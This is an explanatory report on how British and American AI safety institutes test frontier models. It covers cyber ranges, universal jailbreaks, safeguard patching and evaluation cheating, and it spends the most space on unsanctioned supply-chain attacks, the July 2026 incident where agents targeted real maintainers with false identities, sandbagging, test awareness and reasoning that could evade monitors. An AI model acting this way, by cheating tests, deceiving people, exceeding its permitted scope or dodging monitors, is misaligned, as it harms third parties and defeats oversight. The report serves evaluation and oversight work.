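Later that month, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its average is close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which came out about five months before Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 fits the range that the UK institute had just published.

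Kimi K3 trails the leading models by a few months overall, but it was much weaker at a particularly serious kind of attack. The institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to use one to run code of its choosing, whereas the leading models did so for 20 on average.

### What the scores leave out about real targets

A model that finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts would not necessarily break into 3 of 10 companies, because the range has no security staff watching for intruders and no software that blocks them. The model loses nothing by setting off an alarm, whereas on a real network it might lose access at step 5. The designers also ensured that a route to the end existed. AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview result that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but said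 it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The scores could also be too low. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker could use more. An attacker could also step in when the model got stuck, which the test does not allow.

The UK institute plans to add active monitoring and real-time defenders to its ranges. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used models to look for security mistakes in the institute's own cloud computing platform. This was more realistic than a simulation, but unlike an intruder, the staff had permission to look and no reason to hide. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can get into a real company's systems, but a single incident cannot show how often they would succeed.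 No published test yet measures their success rate against a network whose defenders are trying to stop them.

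## Testing safeguards and unprompted behaviour, and getting faults fixed

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network. The institute had first disabled the models' safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so the result doesn't show how much the protected versions would help a customer do the same. To find out, testers attack the safeguards and record how much effort it takes to get past them.

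They also test what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, by giving it a legitimate task and checking whether it does anything harmful along the way. A model that passes this test can still fail a test of its safeguards against misuse, and vice versa.

### How hard a safeguard is to break

Making a weapon or breaking into a company takes many steps, so one harmful answer from a model is seldom enough. The institute's red team therefore looks for universal jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long harmful project. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave as the team's leader, Davies contrasts these with one-off cases in which a model produces something toxic.

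Davies says the time the team's experts need to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. AISI's Trends Report gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison, since 7 hours is 42 times 10 minutes.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The finding was narrower, since it concerned two models and only certain kinds of malicious request. The press release did add that protection varied across companies and that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable.

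A model can be more capable without being harder to jailbreak. Davies found that capability scores explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributed improvements in resistance to developers' engineering work. A company that spends little on safeguards could therefore release a very capable model that is easy to misuse.

Testers also have to judge how serious a jailbreak is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, explains the company's method. OpenAI first checks how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks. It then checks whether the model still performs as well as before, because an attacker has little use for a jailbreak that ruins the code the model writes.

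### Finding, reporting, fixing and retesting

After the institute privately reports a broken safeguard, the developer can retrain the model to refuse, adjust the separate filters that check its conversations, or suspend suspicious accounts sooner. Ideally, the institute attacks the repaired version before anyone publishes the results. Software security works similarly: researchers tell a company about a flaw and give it time to respond. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far that practice could work for AI safeguards.

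When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

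In a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, Davies said that companies receiving these reports "try to fix it, report something back to us," and strengthen their systems together with his team. He is well placed to know, but he has an interest in showing that the work is useful. The article describes his team getting a chatbot, which the newspaper agreed not to name, to produce instructions for making anthrax. The institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

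OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of testing before launch. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long projects such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not appear to make the model worse at hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones.

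For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing and reports that none led to a successful exploit on one of its main hacking benchmarks. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and it says it has put mitigations in place. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. All of this is OpenAI's own account, though its disclosure of the new jailbreaks is some evidence of candour.

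Stricter safeguards can hinder legitimate work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the protected version of Astra for OpenAI. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. A developer could improve the first figure by making its model refuse more often, so readers need both.

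Nobody can patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any lasting protection has to be part of the model itself. In October 2026, AISI reported on one such method, leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models. The method worked well, but someone determined to undo it might be able to do so by training the model further.

### How much to conclude from a patch

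When a developer patches a jailbreak, an unknown number of others remain. A team that finds one jailbreak in six hours can probably find another if it keeps looking, and the institute's success in every round of the GPT-5.6 tests supports this. The patch may also be narrow if the developer has trained its filters to recognise little beyond the reported attack.

A failed search for jailbreaks is better evidence, but how much better depends on how the search was done. The four private organisations found no jailbreaks in Astra that met the criteria for severity, while OpenAI's searches found jailbreaks that it thought worth fixing. Some of those might not have met the criteria either. But much of OpenAI's testing also had advantages that outsiders lacked, including access to the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. One part of its automated testing used the equivalent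 of about 200,000 hours on a single high-end AI chip.

The time testers take to break a system also gives information about attacks that nobody has found yet. If the same team, with the same access and list of requests, needs ten minutes to break one version, an hour for the next and a day for the one after, the easy attacks are probably running out. If the time stays at six hours after every patch, the developer is fixing individual attacks without making the system much stronger.

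A single break time is mostly luck, however. Suppose, as a simplification, that the team has the same small chance of success in every minute of work. If two models are equally hard to break, the probability that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

Chance alone would at least double the time in a third of such comparisons, but would raise it 40-fold in only about 2.4 per cent. The institute's 40-fold figure is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although it would be weaker evidence if the institute had picked the two most different models from a long list. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours in Davies's talk are practically the same.

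Break times are also a poor guide to the effort a criminal would need. Someone attacking a model through an ordinary account could lose that account before finding a jailbreak, a risk the institute's staff presumably don't face. But a criminal who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, so others don't have to repeat the work. Automation may make expert hours a less useful measure too. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

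### Harm that nobody requested

The institute has published tests of unprompted behaviour since at least November 2025, when it reported on three Claude models. In one test, the institute places a model in a simulated AI company and checks whether the model sabotages safety research. GPT-6 Astra never sabotaged the research, but it performed much worse in a new test that the institute based on recent incidents. In one of those incidents, in July 2026, agents in the institute's own cyber tests targeted real people and organisations.

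The new test was about *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people build into their own products. The testers gave the model a difficult hacking exercise with a legitimate target. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. The testers then watched whether the model would leave the exercise and attack public software projects to get what it needed.

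The model being tested had no access to real systems. Other language models simulated the response to each command, and an auditor model could rewind a run and try a different approach. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, like those agents use when a task is too long for their memory. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that this let the testers start late in a long task without running all of it. The testers could read the model's full reasoning, and they switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards to see everything it might do.

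Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It created fake identities to deceive developers, argued against accurate security reviews from fake accounts, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. OpenAI had published earlier figures from the institute's test in its system card on 3 September, along with results from a simulation of its own:

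| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain simulation, published 28 September | 29.2% | 6.3% | UK institute |
| Earlier figures, instructions silent on internet access | 60 of 499 (12%) | Not given | UK institute, published by OpenAI |
| Earlier figures, instructions more explicitly ruling it out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | Not given | UK institute, published by OpenAI |
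| Simulated coding tasks, serious misbehaviour | 34 of 54,218 (0.063%) | 73 of 54,218 (0.135%) | OpenAI |

The difference between 12 and 29.2 per cent may come from changes to the scenarios, the model or the definition of an attack. In the earlier figures, a clearer instruction cut the rate thirtyfold. Two attacks in 500 runs give a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. A rate in that range would still worry a company that ran thousands of agents on this kind of work.

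The 29.2 per cent comes from scenarios the institute designed to resemble situations in which models had already gone wrong, and most customers never give a model a job like that. The institute also switched off safeguards that it thinks would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack someone's software in public use, but the test does show that the tendency exists when those safeguards are off or fail.

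The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on the task. In its own simulation, OpenAI had both models continue coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Its monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, flagged Astra about half as often as Sol. Astra may well be better behaved than its predecessor in routine coding and worse in a hard hacking exercise, so either result alone could be misleading.

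The institute considers *simulation awareness* the main limitation of its results. Astra often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think nobody could get hurt, the results would be much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits.

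Astra considered the limits of the exercise in every run of a subset especially likely to lead to an attack, but often went ahead anyway. It also frequently asked for permission, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

Runs without an attack also need to be read, because models can hold back for different reasons. When the institute investigated its July incident, it found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reasoned about practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of setting up the accounts it needed. Anthropic's Opus 5 described such an attack as "categorically out of scope", according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Counting attacks would not distinguish these runs, but Mythos 5 might have gone ahead if the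 obstacles had disappeared. The institute chose these excerpts for clarity, so they do not show how common either kind of reasoning was.

A fault like this is harder to patch than a jailbreak because there is no single attack to block. OpenAI released Astra with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. The monitor runs alongside the model and does not approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges.

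A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also works less well if the model can control what it writes in that reasoning. In another of the institute's tests, Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time with Astra and did not test whether it could use this ability to evade a monitor.

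## How the tests go wrong

Testers read a model's reasoning partly to check that it solved a task the way they intended. If the model took a forbidden shortcut, its score may be too high. Other faults make scores too low. A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when models in one of the UK institute's tests targeted real people.

### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, examined how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on the institute's hacking tasks. It defined cheating as pursuing the goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target and probed the testing software for the answer.

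Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A separate language model, the monitor, read the reasoning and actions in every run and marked any attempt to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model, from which the Wilson formula gives the intervals:

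| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

GPT-5.4 probably cheated more than Mythos Preview, but the differences between models next to each other in the table could easily be due to chance. The intervals treat every run as independent, so they are too narrow if many runs repeated the same tasks. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and it thinks the way a developer trains a model matters more.

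The rates are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. If it caught only 80 per cent of cases, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be nearly 18 per cent. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand.

The effect of cheating on a score depends on how testers count it. Suppose a model solves its task honestly in 190 of 475 runs and gets the flag by cheating in another 67. A tester who misses the cheating will report a success rate of 54 per cent. Counting the 67 runs as failures gives 40 per cent, and leaving them out gives 47 per cent. The 40 per cent figure could be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving the runs out can make the score too high if models cheat mostly on hard tasks, because the remaining tasks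 are easier.

Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor check, because the models in the study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning often didn't help either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of its cheating cases and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent. The institute couldn't check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

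Testers therefore have to examine what the model did. AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes and that, as far as they know, no undetected cheating has affected the results. This is more reassuring about crude tricks than subtle ones, which a reviewer could miss. The review takes time that testers may not have before a launch, and it cannot always make a result reliable. For example, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

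### Budgets that are too small

A model can also score badly because the testers stopped it too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cyber security, and varied how much computing power the models could use. More computing power raised success rates by up to 25 per cent, with some of the largest gains in hacking and software, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

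Newer models gained more from the extra computing, so a fixed cap on it holds back the newest models most. This can make progress look slower than it is, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) points out. The institute warned in July 2026 that tests run with limited computing could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model's risk and misjudge whether to release it, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

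Testers can check for this problem by plotting the score against the amount spent. METR (2026) suggests that a single score is fine if the curve has flattened, but that the measure needs to account for spending if the curve is still rising steeply. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens on hacking tasks, and some models solved tasks that no model had solved before.

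Testing with budgets that large is expensive. Running the institute's 96 narrow tasks five times each, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most about $1,000 at the price of Opus 4.6's attempts on The Last Ones. With 50 times as many tokens per attempt, testing one model could cost up to $51,000. The British institute can afford that, but a smaller one testing many models might not. Institutes can save money by spending more on some tests than on others. AISI has released a tool for this called optstop, which keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

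### Tasks that have become too easy

A test is *saturated* when a model passes nearly every task, and a bigger budget doesn't help. The UK institute had this problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If one model scores 97 per cent and another 99, the gap may come from a few faulty tasks.

Saturation also weakens an important argument for safety. In November 2024, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, in which a developer claims that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, such as hacking. The argument depends on finding tasks that the model fails. If the model passes them all, the developer has to show that its safeguards will work, which is harder.

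Tests quickly become too easy for new models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Testers respond by building harder tasks, as the UK institute did with its hardened network. But METR expects many benchmarks based on human abilities to stop being useful as models get very good. Designers may also find it harder to check that a very difficult task has a solution, and impossible tasks can make models misbehave.

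### Models that recognise a test

*Test awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. This is a problem when the model then acts differently than it would in real use. A model that behaves better when observed will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*) will look less capable. A model can also look less safe than it is, because it may take the test for a game and do things it would refuse to do in real use.

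Models can learn a lot about their testers. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testers try to make scenarios more realistic, but they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. In the institute's tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 said less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test. According to the website Nexairi Mentis, both could still tell tests from real use when asked directly. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it.

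A model may also write that it is in a test without believing it. Anthropic examined an incident in which its Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote that it thought it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make that evidence even clearer, and the model still took offensive actions.

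Testers learn more by changing the evidence like this than by asking the model what it believes. If a model stops when it learns that its target is real, it probably acted as it did because it believed the target wasn't real. If it continues, testers have less reason to dismiss its behaviour as play-acting.

### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

Four days after it published the cheating study, the institute began to lose control of one of its own tests. The study had described an earlier warning sign, when a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems during a task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The institute strengthened its systems afterwards, but the agents in the next incident attacked other people.

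AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful.

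Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs influenced each other, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5 does this about a fifth of the time, even in this test. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

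The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools; they had not escaped from their isolated environment. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

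The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and made the incident public the next day. In a statement to Axios, reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for broader discussion of how to test such agents safely. By then staff had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

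At first, the institute did not know whether the main agent understood that its targets were real. The agent had reasoned that the website was probably genuine but that the developers it contacted were part of the exercise. In October the institute replayed the situation with a summary stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that continuing would do harm, then continued anyway. It wrongly described real targets as simulated but never described simulated targets as real, which suggests that it was finding reasons to continue.

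According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic did its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The institute's mistakes therefore can't fully explain the attack, since the other models usually didn't start it from the same position. But the 83 per cent applies only to runs that reach that point, and most runs may never reach it.

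### New rules for dangerous tests

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes. It would allow internet access only where staff could justify it, and control that access more closely. It would monitor tests as they ran, with the ability to block actions. It would design tests on the assumption that a model might exceed its instructions, and check that every task had a legitimate solution.

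AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that all three changes were in place and most evaluation work could resume. The institute called this the first phase, so some tests remained on hold and more security work was still to come. The new limits may also lower scores, because an agent may be unable to download a tool it would have had in June. Testers therefore need to rerun older models under the new rules before comparing them with newer ones.

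Developers imposed conditions too, after similar incidents at several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its models and resumed them on 31 August. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that outside testers who use versions with weaker safeguards must now isolate them, keep them off the internet by default, check security beforehand and watch the whole test. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that they must confirm whether the tasks are possible. These precautions are sensible, but they also let a company set terms for the people who examine it.

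The US centre published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the American cyber security agency on 16 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices include giving agents access only to approved network addresses and restarting a test only when senior leaders accept the risk.

### How to check a published evaluation

A headline that says a new model can take over a company's network is easier to interpret if the reader knows how many times the testers ran the model and how they counted successes. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that many evaluations report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Both numbers are useful,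 but the higher one applies to an attacker who can keep trying after failing.

The *budget*, the token or time limit for a test, matters most when the model fails. Testers should report it, along with whether the model was still making progress when the budget ran out. If it was, the failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

A reader should check whether the model's safeguards were on or off during the test. A company can make a model look safe by publishing only the result with safeguards on, and a journalist can make it look alarming by not mentioning that the testers had turned them off.

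A careful report also states who or what checked the transcripts for cheating, how many runs contained it and whether those runs counted as failures. The same check can find software bugs that stopped a model from solving a task, which AISI gives as one reason not to rely on pass rates alone.

Finally, it helps to know who chose the tasks, and whether they did so before seeing the results. The choice of tasks accounted for much of the disagreement between DeepSeek and the US centre over how far the V4 Pro model trailed its American rivals.

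## Reporting results, writing guidance and funding research

Readers can check a test's budget or safeguards only if someone publishes the details. Most findings first go to people who aren't required to share them, and the version the public eventually sees is usually much shorter than what the testers wrote.

### Who sees a finding

Suppose testers find a jailbreak that gets a model to write working attack code. The developer gets the fullest account and decides how much of it to put in the system card. A customer who reads the card may learn how many hours the jailbreak took to find, but not how it works. Leaving out the prompts protects the public, but if the developer also leaves out that nobody retested the fix, that omission mainly protects the company.

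The reported numbers can also depend on who publishes them. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a rate of supply-chain attacks less than half the rate the UK institute published in its own report 25 days later. The test may have changed in between, but anyone who read only the card saw the lower figure.

Security agencies can receive classified details, such as which step towards a weapon a model helped with. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 also lets the director of the NSA decide when to share cyber assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026). If the director withholds a result from a developer, its engineers may not know what to fix.

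Ministers usually want to know whether they need to act, and qualifications are easily lost before the results reach them. The British institute has direct access to the top of government because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. The same article says the US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government's export order took them offline in June, but the tests apparently had little influence on the decision.

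Transformer also compared the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable. The cards list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that the US centre found. The UK team is more than three times as large, so it may well find more. But developers choose what to include in the cards, and some US findings may have stayed in private or classified reports.

### What the UK institute publishes

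Between February and October 2026, AISI published about 40 posts. Some announced partnerships, but most described results, methods or software. A July post described the institute's attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally, which outsiders could hardly have studied without the companies' help. The institute also submits work to journals, and in December 2025 *Science* published its large study of how AI models persuade people.

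The Frontier AI Trends Report came out the same month. It compared older and newer models using two years of the institute's own evaluations, to show how quickly AI was changing. Its main findings were that models had overtaken human experts on written biology questions and were improving quickly at hacking, and that some safeguards had become much harder to break, though none had held.

This format is more useful to a minister planning several years ahead than to a company choosing between two products. It also goes out of date quickly. Within about two months, the institute had sharply raised the report's estimate of how fast models were improving at hacking.

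AISI also publishes shorter briefings between such reports. In its July comparison of open and closed models, it said it had picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking, and that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were released. Naming the next model in advance makes it harder for AISI to quietly drop an inconvenient result, though readers still can't tell how many of its other tests go unpublished.

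### How the US centre stopped publishing

Accounts of the timing of the American halt differ by about two months. The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on 9 June 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources said that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally.

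That is the only reason anyone has reported, and no official gave it on the record. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. The article also described a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing, and the White House had made the centre take down an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

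AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, gives the later date. It says Congress started asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had written to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios about it on 26 June, so the halt began in early June. It was not complete, since the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July.

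Both July reports were about Chinese models. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment names the Chinese models but gives the leading American models' results as an average, without naming the models. It is unclear whether the White House made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the rule for a few weeks.

Even these reports may have been narrower than before. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why the government had blocked the centre's assessments (Khanna, 2026). Under the President's AI Action Plan, the centre was also to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that the latest evaluations left this out, according to press reports he cited. He asked for answers by 1 September.

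Outsiders had little more success with the framework for reviewing unreleased models. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an explanation of the rules on access to advanced models, MeriTalk reported in *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the pages revealed very little of the framework. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

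### The arguments for secrecy and openness

Some secrecy is necessary. Criminals can use a jailbreak that hasn't been patched, and a developer can train its model on published test questions. A report that ranks models by hacking ability could also help an attacker choose one. But this last argument does not fit the July exceptions well, because attackers can freely download Chinese open-weight models, whereas a developer can restrict who uses a closed model.

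Officials might also worry that companies will stop volunteering their models if the results embarrass them, but the British experience suggests this risk is manageable. The UK institute has published unflattering results about both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the reported interruption to its access in September came from a White House request.

Budd argued for openness on the grounds that other researchers can build on published findings and companies can use them to avoid unsafe Chinese products. He accepted that security agencies should be involved and asked only that the centre publish "to the extent possible". The five Democrats made a commercial argument that covered access to models as well as information. They warned that customers who face sudden restrictions from a process they can't see may turn to Chinese models. The letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) says that clear standards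 "will strengthen, not weaken, national security".

AP compares the centre with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect because some details of an AI test could help an attacker, while crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But much of what a reader needs to judge an AI test would give an attacker little help, such as the success rate, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. The UK institute publishes this kind of information while holding back details of its riskiest tasks. There is a strong case for hiding prompts and test questions, but a much weaker one for hiding whole assessments, particularly once a developer has had time to fix the faults.

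### Guidance for developers

The American centre kept producing guidance after its assessments stopped. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened a draft for public comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, which the trials with laboratory novices tried to measure.

NIST AI 800-1, the centre's best-known guidance on misuse, came out as a draft in July 2024 and as a second draft in January 2025. It recommends that developers work out, before they build a model, how people might misuse it, and that they protect the weights from theft. They should then measure the risk, release the model only once that risk is under control, and watch for misuse afterwards.

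Later documents deal more with measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models and agents. The draft's stated aims include making evaluations easier to reproduce. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, criticises testers who mix up different measures of performance or fail to say how uncertain a score is. AI 800-4 gathers practitioners' views and published research on monitoring AI systems after release.

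The centre began its work on agents by asking for advice in January, through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In October, after the summer's escapes, the centre and two security agencies issued their ten voluntary practices for handling incidents.

The British institute often gives guidance through worked examples. It published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. Three months later it published an example safety case that shows how a developer could use such evaluations to argue that its protection against misuse is good enough. A developer can copy the structure and put in its own evidence.

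Its guidance of 12 October 2026 is broader. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as dealing with gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models. The institute set out the technical practices it considers most urgent and how it intends to develop them with industry, so the guidance is closer to a plan of work than a standard a company could already claim to meet.

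These documents are voluntary and developers don't have to report whether they follow them, so it is hard to say how many have adopted them. A company may have followed the same practice already, or may cite a document without changing anything. Government purchasing could give the American guidance more force. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre supports evaluations when the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, acquires AI for a government platform called USAi. A company that wants the contract has a commercial reason to do well in the tests.

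The clearest case of adoption is the UK institute's testing software, Inspect. It saves evaluators work, whereas a guidance document usually gives them more.

### Research grants and partnerships

The UK institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds alignment research. In February 2026 it announced a first group of 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. The partners include the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Their money lets the institute fund more work, but it also makes some of the researchers who study these companies' systems partly dependent on them for funding.

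An earlier programme dealt with *systemic safety*, or how society copes with AI once it is widely used. The institute offered up to £200,000 per project in October 2024 and announced 20 awards the following April, so the grants total at most £4 million. It has also offered bounties for new tests and paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about automating their work.

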